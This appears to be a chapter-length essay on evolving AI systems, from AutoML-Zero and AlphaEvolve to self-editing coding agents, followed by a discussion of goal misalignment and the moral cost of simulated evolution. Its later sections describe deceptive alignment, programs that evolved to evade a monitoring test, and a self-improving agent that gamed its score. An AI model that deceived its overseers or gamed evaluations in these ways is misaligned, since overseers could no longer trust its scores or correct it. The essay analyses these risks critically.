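*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) evolved complete learning algorithms from empty programs. Each program had three parts. Setup prepared the memory, Predict gave an answer for each example, and Learn adjusted the memory after seeing the correct answer. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, replace all the instructions in one part, or change what an instruction acted on. Programs could use 65 operations that people typically learn by high school, with no derivatives and nothing specific to machine learning.

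A few such operations are enough for gradient descent on a simple problem. Suppose Predict multiplies the input by a stored weight. Learn subtracts the prediction from the correct answer, multiplies the difference by the input and by 0.01, and adds the result to the weight. With a weight of 2, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9, the prediction is 6 and the error is 3. The weight rises by 0.09 to 2.09, and the next prediction for the same input is 6.27. Without the final addition, the weight would never change, so the program would not learn.

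Working programs are so rare that even for a trivial task, there may be as few as one in 10¹². Each cycle of the search picked ten programs at random from a population, mutated a copy of the best one, and removed the oldest program from the population. Between 100 and 1,000 processors did this in parallel for five days, each evaluating 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. A run therefore covered roughly 10¹¹ to 4 × 10¹² programs.

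The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. On simple image-recognition tasks, it then found algorithms that beat such a network, using known techniques such as averaging the weights over time. When training data was scarce, it evolved something like dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

So random mutation and selection can find the method behind modern AI, at least on a small scale. But Real and colleagues supplied the tasks and divided each program into Setup, Predict and Learn, which built in the assumption that a good program will learn from examples with correct answers. The networks had only two layers, and an algorithm with more interacting parts would be much harder to find by chance.

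*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, presents a more powerful discovered rule. The rule is a neural network that determines how a learning agent adjusts its behaviour and predictions after each stretch of experience. On Atari games it beat human-designed rules, with a typical score of 13.86, where 1 is the score of a human player. It also worked on other games that were not used to discover it, and a version discovered on a wider range of environments did better still.

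The outer loop of that search used gradient descent, not evolution. Many agents learned with the current rule, and the system calculated how small changes to the rule's parameters would have affected their rewards. The result supports Clune's view that machines can discover better learning algorithms than people can, and his remark that the outer loop need not be evolutionary.

### What a language model changes

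Most random mutations to a working program break it. A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, so it can propose the kind of change a programmer might make.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) measured how reliable these proposals are. They recorded 121 runs of four systems that use language models as the variation operator, and picked 36 moments when a run reached a new best score. For each moment, they gave a model the same prompt ten more times. In the median case, every new program ran and passed the evaluator's checks. Almost none was identical to the original program, but the median score was 76 percent of the original's. All these prompts had led to a success before, so a typical prompt may do worse.

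In the Price equation, random mutation tends to make the transmission term negative, because offspring are on average worse than their parents. A good enough language model can make this term positive, so programs improve even without selection. This makes a search much faster, but also makes it harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from selection.

Suppose a better program needs three changes, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any one proposal. All three will appear together about once in a million proposals. Selection, which keeps each change when it appears and then looks for the next, needs only about 300 proposals, a saving of 99.97 percent. If a language model gets each change right half the time, all three will appear together about once in eight proposals. Selection then needs about six, so it saves only a quarter of the work.

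In their survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that older self-improving programs had to search through low-level instructions or raw network weights, and that language models drastically reduce the number of changes worth considering. For example, in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) evolved learning-based optimisers in just 100 steps. One language-model agent edited the optimiser's code, while a second edited the first agent's instructions and its own. Starting from a naive template, the search produced optimisers that outperformed human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. AutoML-Zero tested at least a billion times as many programs, but the comparison is rough because the tasks were different and a naive template is a much better start than AutoML-Zero's empty program.

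### AlphaEvolve

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. It works like this:

1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program and writes an evaluator, which is the fitness function.
2. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas, and a slower, more capable one supplies fewer but better ones.
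4. The evaluator runs the new program, checks that its output is valid and scores it.
5. The best valid programs go into the database, which also preserves different kinds of program so that the search does not settle on one too early. Then the system returns to step 2.

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlap, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. A naive program might arrange 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit the last one, with a radius of 0.041, into a gap between four others, for a total of 2.541. AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586. The problem suits evolutionary search because a computer can check any arrangement almost instantly, and every slightly better arrangement gets a slightly better score.

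Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced the system and reported trials on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central one without overlapping.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of numbers, including complex numbers, with 48 multiplications. The method taught in schools takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice multiplies four-by-four tables with 7 × 7, or 49. AlphaEvolve found its method by evolving a program that used gradient descent to search for multiplication methods. The successful version of the program came after 15 mutations.

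Google also uses the system in its own operations. A scheduling rule it found recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. The system sped up a core operation in training Gemini by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, reports that the company regularly uses the system to design its AI chips. The update also credits the system with cutting surplus writes to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20 percent, and with producing quantum circuits that have a tenth of the error of earlier ones.

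These are real gains on systems that skilled engineers had already worked on. But the company chose which successes to publish, and it did not compare them with what the same models would have achieved without evolution.

People also contribute more than the five steps suggest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies AlphaEvolve to a wide range of mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. Google DeepMind says most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would steer it towards valid solutions.

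### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Unlike AlphaEvolve, which improves programs for others to use, the Darwin Gödel Machine improves its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel Machine, which would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

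The system evolves coding agents. Each agent consists of a language model and the software around it, which provides tools and instructions and determines how the model goes about a task. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start an archive with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files.
2. Choose a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
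3. The parent examines records of its own performance on coding tasks, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it.
4. Test the new agent on ten tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it then solves over 40 percent and ranks among the top two, test it on another 140.
5. Add the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Return to step 2.

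The numbers in step 4 are for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents have to fix problems in existing software. Over 80 iterations, the best score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent.

The Polyglot result also shows why the final test matters. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0 percent, over seven points more than on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about the same on both. With only 50 tasks, chance typically moves a score by six or seven points, so picking the highest of many scores selects partly for luck.

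Zhang and colleagues tested two parts of the design by removing them. In one version, the original agent made all the changes, so improved agents never edited themselves. This version did well at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The other version had no archive, so each change built on the latest working agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system outperformed both versions on both benchmarks. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent had two points where an agent scored worse than its parent, which resembles the path to EQU in Avida.

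The first comparison matters more for self-improvement because it suggests that agents that are better at coding are also better at improving agents. But neither comparison shows how well the original agent would have done with 80 independent attempts at rewriting itself.

The agents' language model stayed fixed, and evolution changed only the software around it. One evolved feature let agents replace particular lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another had them attempt a task several times and used a model to choose the best attempt, which is a form of repeated sampling.

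The improvements carried over to models that the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original software solved 19.0 percent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved software 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The search had therefore found tools and working methods that were useful beyond a single benchmark. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

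The scores are badly out of date. Most of the runs used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and agents built on 2026 models have scored over 70 percent on Polyglot.

### The successors of 2026

Later systems changed how the search chooses parents, what it can edit and how it scores the results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by the combined success rate of each agent and its descendants, instead of the agent's own score. Suppose agent A has solved 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants 20 of 60, while agent B has solved 8 of 20 and its descendants 40 of 60. A is the better coder, but A and its descendants have solved 32 of 80 tasks, or 40 percent, compared with 48 of 80, or 60 percent, for B and its descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because B's design seems easier to improve.

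HyperAgents addresses a limitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which relies on the fact that editing an agent is a coding task. Getting better at a task like reviewing scientific papers does not make an agent better at rewriting itself. Each member of the HyperAgents archive therefore contains one agent that does the task and another that edits the code of both.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) combined these two ideas and let the fitness function evolve as well. The name refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species has to keep adapting because its competitors do. In the coding experiments, one kind of agent wrote code and another reviewed it. Along with the usual tests, the reviewer's judgments helped determine which coders became parents.

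Coders and reviewers could drift together towards code that impresses the reviewer but doesn't work. To prevent this, Iacob and colleagues kept one reviewer in place for a fixed period while the search evolved possible replacements. A replacement took over only if it agreed more closely than the current reviewer with a fixed set of real decisions about whether to accept code. The system then erased every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never compared scores from different reviewers.

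They tested the coders on DeepSWE, a more recent benchmark, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. The baseline combined HyperAgents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's way of choosing parents, and had a fixed fitness function. In both searches the coders ran at low reasoning effort, while the agent that edited their code ran at high effort:

| Reasoning effort in the final test | GPT-6 Astra with simple software | Fixed fitness function | Red Queen Gödel Machine |
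|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low reasoning effort, the model scored 13 points higher with the evolved software than with simple software. At high effort, the evolved software added less than three points, and the software from the baseline search added none. Letting the model think for longer could therefore replace much of what evolution found.

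The difference between the two searches is also uncertain. All six scores for evolved agents are multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the final test had 28 tasks or a small multiple of that. With 28 tasks, 82.1 and 75.0 percent would be 23 and 21 correct solutions, and a difference of two could easily be due to chance. On Polyglot, the gap was smaller, at 71.7 against 69.9 percent, though the Red Queen version used less computation.

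Evolving the judge may be more useful where no test exists. Iacob and colleagues also evolved agents that write scientific papers alongside agents that review them. The share of papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8 to 40.5 percent. Human decisions guided how the reviewers evolved, but no human judged whether the new papers were better.

### Does evolution beat repeated sampling?

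The simplest alternative to evolution is to ask a language model for many independent solutions and keep the best. If this works as well with the same amount of compute, the success of these systems is mostly evidence about language models rather than about evolutionary search.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the comparison directly. Because AlphaEvolve's code is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, where Risi works. They also tried a method between sampling and evolution that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully. This method uses the programs' scores only at the end, to choose the best one.

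| Tasks | Budget for each method | Plain sampling | Sampling with earlier programs shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on 4 | On 6 |
| 10 optimisation problems from programming contests | 50 programs per problem | Beat ShinkaEvolve on 8 | On 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | Matched or beat AIDE, another evolutionary system, on 2 | On 6 |

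Plain sampling did clearly worse only in the machine-learning competitions, which reward step-by-step refinement. Showing the model earlier programs was enough to close the gap, so inheritance (building on earlier work) seems to have mattered more there than selection for high scores.

Gideoni and colleagues found that the way people set up a problem often mattered more than the search method. On one problem in mathematical analysis, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods they tested matched it. When they rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best known circle packing in three out of three runs with the advice and one out of three without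 it.

They also had the methods design software for answering competition mathematics questions. In more careful tests, the designs from plain sampling and ShinkaEvolve did about equally well, and neither beat asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. Luck in the selection had made the evolved designs look better than they were, as with the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot.

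The budgets in these comparisons were small. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, whereas the two sampling methods found 438 and ShinkaEvolve found 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so this doesn't show that evolution caused the better result. But one would expect evolution to help on this kind of problem, because a model is unlikely to write down the whole answer at once. Gideoni and colleagues think their conclusions hold at larger budgets, and cite work on mathematical proofs in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

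A more serious weakness is that their budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run on each mathematical problem. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. On a task about sending data between computers in the cloud, the method EvoX ranked last by the expected score of a single run but first by the best score from all 40. Rankings based on one run are therefore unreliable, whichever side comes out ahead.

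Oved and colleagues also looked at how to divide a fixed number of proposals between starting new runs and continuing existing ones. With about 800 proposals on one scheduling task, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps, while another method, OpenEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22 steps, which is much closer to repeated sampling. More steps often did not help. On another task, the highest-scoring program exploited a gap in the evaluator.

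In at least one controlled test, evolution clearly beat prompting alone. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved small programs that control how a mobile network shares its capacity. Every method got 64 proposals from the same model, with the same task description and evaluator, and ten runs. Prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals, but all three evolutionary versions kept improving. Many other comparisons don't include sampling without evolution. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for instance, reports that its system beat two other evolutionary systems on six of nine problems under matched conditions, but this can't show whether any of the three needed evolution.

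Pelleriti and colleagues' records help explain why the advantage is often small. Although each run made 100 attempts, the winning program was typically only four to six generations from the starting one, and most of the other attempts were on branches that did not lead to it. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage.

In mathematics, too, many of the gains late in a run came from adjusting numbers rather than from new ideas. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with a standard method, using only 24 trials per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the entire run. Evolutionary search may therefore be useful for finding a new approach but wasteful for refining it.

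The comparisons fit the earlier calculation about three changes. Selection adds little when a model can produce most of a solution in one go, but evolution should have an advantage when the solution needs a longer chain of improvements and each one improves the score. Better models will solve more of today's benchmark problems in one go, which reduces the need for evolution on those benchmarks, but researchers can then apply it to harder problems.

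### Whether self-improvement speeds up

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of improvement that people often confuse: a better answer to one task, a lasting improvement to a system, and an improvement to the process that produces improvements. AlphaEvolve's circle packings are an example of the first, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's new editing tools are an example of the second. Only the third could make progress accelerate, as might happen if an agent improved the agent that improves other agents.

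Progress tapered off sooner when the original agent made all the changes, which is some evidence of the third kind. But it doesn't show that self-editing makes progress accelerate. For that, later agents would have to produce larger gains than earlier ones for the same cost, over many generations, and experiments with these systems have not established that they do. In the DeepSWE experiment, the search with a fixed fitness function stopped finding better coders well before the end of its run.

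AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the models it runs on, which closes a different kind of loop. The effect so far is small. If every new version of Gemini allowed another 1 percent cut in training time, halving the training time would take 69 versions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI's growing participation in research does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process in which each improvement makes the next one easier.

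Companies are nevertheless investing in these methods. Google began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). Researchers at Sakana AI worked on both ShinkaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### Starting with a mind and starting without one

In all the systems built on language models, the variation operator is a model trained by an enormous amount of gradient descent on human writing. A project to evolve a mind from scratch would have no such model and would have to begin with random changes, as AutoML-Zero did. AutoML-Zero needed at least 10¹¹ programs to find learning algorithms a few lines long. If the Darwin Gödel Machine had made random changes to its own code, hardly any of its 80 new agents would have run.

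Their success is therefore good evidence for the weak form of the proposal but very little for the strong form. It doesn't reduce Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for repeating evolution, because the systems avoid that computation by starting from a model that can already program.

They are closer to Turing's plan for a child machine. When an agent reads its own failures and proposes a new feature, the language model does part of the job Turing gave to the experimenter.

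A supporter of the strong form could reply that language models might help with that too, by writing simulated worlds, designing increasingly difficult tests and screening out mutations that are bound to fail. Shulman and Bostrom hoped for these kinds of savings. The approach might work, but it would be a strange way to obtain human-level AI, since the project would already depend on a system with many of the abilities it was trying to evolve.

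A better reply is that natural selection also began with blind mutation and later improved its own methods. Sexual reproduction and the organisation of the genome both affect which variations appear and how often they are useful. An artificial search might likewise evolve a good variation operator instead of taking one from a trained model. The agents that edit their own editing instructions show that a search can modify its own variation operator, but they all start with a trained model. Supporting the reply would require evidence of a search that starts without one, as AutoML-Zero did, and whose mutations succeed increasingly often because of what earlier mutations built.

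## What evolved systems would want, and the moral cost of evolving them

If such a search produced a human-level mind from random beginnings, its builders would know what they had selected for, because they wrote the fitness function, but not what the mind wanted. Selection keeps candidates whose behaviour scores well, whatever causes that behaviour. Evolution favoured those of our ancestors who left many descendants, yet few people today try to have as many children as they can, and many use contraception.

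*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes three things that "goal" can mean. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get, which normally includes not harming anyone. The explicit incentives are what the algorithm rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting creatures pursue, if they can learn. A badly chosen fitness function makes the explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective. Even a perfect fitness function can produce creatures whose own incentives differ from it. Hunger, for example, once kept people alive but now leads many to eat too much.

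### How selection could produce the wrong goals

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out how this could happen in any search, whether it uses evolution or gradient descent. With the steps separated, the argument runs as follows:

1. A search selects candidates by their output. It does not check what they are aiming at, if anything.
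2. When a task varies enough, the best candidates may be ones that work out what to do for themselves, by looking for plans that score well on some internal standard.
3. Many different internal standards lead to the same behaviour in the situations where selection takes place.
4. Rough substitutes for the selection criterion are often easier to find and cheaper to use than the criterion itself, so a search will tend to reach them first.
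5. In new situations the substitute and the criterion can come apart, while the system stays as good at planning as before.

The search can therefore produce a system that skilfully pursues a goal nobody selected for. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its internal goal a mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is how to make that goal match what the search selects for.

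Hubinger and colleagues support step 2 with a toy model. A search can use its fixed budget on ready-made responses or on building a candidate that does its own searching. Each situation needs its own ready-made response, but the ability to search works in all of them. Suppose the budget is 10,000 units and an ability of strength *x* takes *x*² units to build. With 10 situations, the best *x* is only 5, and nearly all the budget goes to ready-made responses. With 200 situations, it is best to use the whole budget on an ability of strength 100, which is twice what ready-made responses would provide in each situation. Hubinger and colleagues see the same pattern in nature, where plants follow simple fixed rules and people can plan for conditions that none of their ancestors met. They also say that the conditions under which a search produces planners are very poorly understood, so step 2 is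 a hypothesis.

Step 3 is easier to accept. An agent might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The goals "go to doors" and "go to red things" would produce identical behaviour in those mazes, and so identical scores. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, only an agent with the first goal would still go to the doors.

For step 4, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cared only about spreading its genes. Before it would avoid stubbing its toe, it would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain doesn't need this reasoning. The genome would also have had to describe genes, which early humans could not perceive, whereas it can specify a liking for food quite briefly in terms of what the senses detect.

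A capable system might also understand the selection criterion without adopting it. It could then score well to protect its own objective, and behave differently once selection stopped. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Scores would not reveal it, because a system that had adopted the criterion would score just as well.

### Does the human example carry over?

Hubinger and colleagues present human evolution as no more than an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Others have leaned on it much harder as a warning about AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that it tells us nothing about systems trained by gradient descent. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when AI abilities suddenly jump and safety methods stop working.)

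Pope argues that natural selection never trained a human being. Selection is the outer loop, which changes genomes by roughly one step per generation. The inner loop is learning within a lifetime. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, and death then erases the results, except for what culture passes on. So people today learned their goals in the modern world, where contraception exists, rather than carrying them over from the savannah. They differ from their ancestors as one training run differs from another. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the network itself at every step, and engineers release the same network they trained.

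*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining a case doesn't make it irrelevant, since that standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison. Pope seems right, though, that the mechanism matters. If people ignore genetic fitness because a genome has little control over what a brain learns, their example is weak evidence about a method that controls the brain directly. But Pope's reply doesn't address the general argument. Gradient descent also judges a network by its output, so in those mazes it can't distinguish a network that seeks doors from one that seeks red things either.

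The reply should not reassure anyone who plans to evolve a mind from scratch. To reproduce the human case, Pope argues, a developer would have to create an inner learner whose own objective makes no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer loop, and let it run without supervision. He calls this "the AI development equivalent of using landmines as hubcaps" and doubts that any sane developer would do it, partly because it wastes computation. But the strong form is close to this arrangement, since it puts an outer loop of selection around lifetimes of unsupervised learning. Pope says the near-total mismatch between human values and genetic fitness was an easily predicted result of such an arrangement. If he is right, developers who copy it should expect a similar mismatch.

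A later critique, *the evolution argument sucks*, supports the same conclusion. It argues that no genome could make an organism reliably want something as abstract as genetic fitness, so evolution's failure to produce such organisms is weak evidence about training. It concedes that people who could specify only an AI's architecture and training settings would probably fail to make it do what they want, but adds that nobody is trying to do this. Researchers who evolve designs and leave the learning to each candidate would be trying something very similar.

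The weak form of the proposal raises fewer of these concerns. An evolution strategy that fine-tunes a language model changes the model's own weights and erases nothing between steps, so in this respect it is more like gradient descent than natural selection. AlphaEvolve's circle-packing programs have no goals to worry about. Self-editing coding agents presumably get most of whatever goals they have from the language model inside them, which evolution left unchanged.

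Some writers deny that the human case is a failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by the measure of genetic fitness, since it greatly increased our numbers. Contraception is also a less clear example than it looks, because people limited the size of their families long before modern methods, sometimes by infanticide. And many people want children for their own sake. These points show that substitute goals can serve a criterion well for a very long time. They are less reassuring to a designer, who needs to know whether a system's goals will still match the criterion when the system has options its ancestors lacked.

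A designer would have some advantages over nature. The fitness function could directly reward treating people well, and the designer could tell the creatures what it rewards, whereas early humans knew nothing about genes. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But a creature could know what is rewarded without valuing it, and deceptive alignment requires that knowledge. Fox breeders did not face this risk, because foxes could not understand the breeding programme.

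### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The gap between what experimenters hope for and what their algorithms reward is much better documented, because it appears in very simple systems. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose experiments surprised them.

In the early 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks controlling their joints. To get creatures that could walk, Sims scored them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they moved by falling over. Some turned somersaults to travel further. When a ten-metre tower topples, its centre moves about five metres sideways, and a taller tower's centre moves further, so selecting for speed favoured tall creatures. Sims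 fixed this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

Charles Ofria's case is more troubling. Ofria was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system paused to measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while, then began to climb again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so the test no longer caught the faster mutants.

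Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. In response, programs evolved to perform the speed-raising tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. Running ten independent tests would have caught all but about one in a thousand such programs, but it would also have favoured programs that performed the tasks more rarely. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

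These programs were not aware of being tested, which supports Harris's point that selection can favour deception without any initial selfish motive. Breeders therefore have less control than the success with dogs and foxes suggests. The solution is encouraging, but it depended on measuring the unwanted trait outside the test, which is easy for copying speed but hard for a tendency to deceive.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection cannot show how often such surprises happen. They believe the most common source of surprise in the field is probably that researchers select for something other than what they intended. In their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues also saw an agent game its score.

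### Creativity and control

Clune, whose case for AI-generating algorithms rests partly on their power to surprise, thinks that this power makes them more dangerous than the manual path. Clune gives several reasons:

- **A sudden arrival.** This is the concern Clune ranks highest. An amount of computation that had produced nothing of interest might start a runaway process once somebody combined the right ingredients, and the researcher might find out only afterwards. Clune thinks this unlikely to happen soon and expects to see signs of progress first.
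- **Bad values.** Designers have less control over the result than if they had built it piece by piece. A world as violently competitive as nature could produce minds inclined to violence, jealousy and deception, because those traits help them to win.
- **Pressure to take the dangerous route.** If fierce competition were the fastest way to produce general AI, or if people merely believed it was, some organisations would have a reason to use it.
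- **Opacity.** An evolved mind would probably be a very large system that nobody understood, at exactly the time when understanding it mattered most.

Of these concerns, opacity differs least between the two paths. Clune admits that ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that using evolved ones might make little practical difference. The concern about values counts more heavily against evolution, because harsh competition is part of the method. Clune published the idea anyway, arguing that someone will follow this path if it is the fastest, and that society is better off knowing the risks in advance. The progress of language models weakens his case for publishing, since evolution no longer looks like the fastest path.

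Ecoffet and colleagues argue that control is especially hard in open-ended search. The score in ordinary training reflects what the engineers want fairly directly, but in open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to something worthwhile. Natural selection, for example, rewarded survival and reproduction, and intelligence was one of many results. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the experimenter to an economic regulator, who sets the rules but can't dictate the products.

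They also question whether experimenters should always want creatures to keep to the explicit incentives. Much of what people value, such as justice, art and intellectual life, came from people using reason for ends other than reproduction. A society that maximised births would eliminate most of it as waste. By the same reasoning, an evolved mind that developed goals beyond its fitness function might be better than one that pursued only what the function rewarded.

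This is a fair point about fitness functions as crude as survival, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome. People approve of the values humans ended up with partly because they judge by those same values. An evolved mind could also outgrow its incentives, but arrive at values we would find worthless or horrifying. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that agents might be more likely to converge on our moral judgments if moral truths are objective and reason can discover them. Even then, a mind might recognise those truths without caring about them.

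Their paper offers few confident recommendations, but it proposes experiments on small systems, while the stakes are low. Researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, split it into copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge. If they diverge widely, controlling the starting conditions will not be enough to control the outcome. Researchers could also have novelty search find as many behaviours as possible for a robot without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This matters because a search normally identifies dangerous candidates by running them.

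*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance that suits a system early on may stop working as the system changes, so its overseers have to keep revising it. The system's values can also shift, and may come from the interaction of many agents, tools and environments rather than from any one component. Passing a test at one stage is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave at the next. An experimenter can avoid part of this problem by ending the search and using a fixed copy of the result, but that gives up the continual innovation that made the search attractive.

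### If the creatures can suffer

The moral cost would remain even if the final mind were entirely benevolent. Natural selection works through starvation, disease and early death, and a program that repeated it would put its creatures through something similar. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of conscious beings inside a computer "mind crime". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argued that mind crime would be especially hard to avoid in evolving human-like intelligence, at least if the process resembled biological evolution.

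The numbers could be vast. Cotra's estimate includes 10²¹ worms alive at any time. If each lived for a month, about 7 × 10³⁰ would live and die in 600 million years, compared with the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever been born.

The conclusion depends first on whether a computer program can feel anything. Clune supports this possibility by imagining a simulation of a person's whole brain and body, accurate down to each subatomic particle, that Clune thinks would probably feel what the person feels. Someone can accept that and still doubt that much cruder simulations feel anything. An evolutionary project would use the crudest simulated neurons that worked, because computation is its main expense.

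The suffering must also matter morally. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This seems hard to deny, but it leaves open which programs have conscious experience.

Finally, the creatures' lives must contain suffering that nothing else justifies. Some might have good lives, and deleting a creature painlessly doesn't make it suffer, though it may still be a loss. Clune asks, without answering, how people should weigh the benefits of general AI against the suffering of virtual agents, and whether they should ban algorithms that cause such suffering in favour of ones that don't.

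The most obvious objection is that simple evolved agents may feel nothing. The robots in Lehman and Stanley's mazes had ten sensors and a small network, and few people would worry about deleting one. Behaviour that looks like fear or pain is not strong evidence of either. Ofria's programs in effect played dead in front of a predator, but selection can produce that behaviour in a short piece of code that feels nothing. Nearly all of the 7 × 10³⁰ lives are those of worms, so on this view they would not count towards the moral cost.

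Someone who relies on expected values could answer that even a one-in-a-million chance that such worms suffer is as bad as 7 × 10²⁴ worms certainly suffering. But the same reasoning would make almost any large computation morally alarming, and nobody has a principled way to choose the probability.

The objection about simple agents doesn't apply to the later stages of a project that aims at a human-level mind. If the project follows anything like the path of evolution, it has to pass through creatures comparable to crows and apes. If a hard step from there took a million runs, each with 10,000 creatures per generation for 100,000 generations, that would be 10¹⁵ lives, about 10,000 times the number of people who have ever been born. Each of those creatures would be at least as complex as a crow.

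A careful project could reduce the harm. The more efficient searches that Shulman and Bostrom hoped for would need fewer creatures, and the project could store the creatures it did not select instead of deleting them. It could also try to leave out pain, but pain helps animals learn to avoid injury, and if something like it is useful for learning in general, selection for learning might produce it even if no one designed it in. The researchers would then have to recognise it in minds they did not design, and they have no agreed test for it even in animals.
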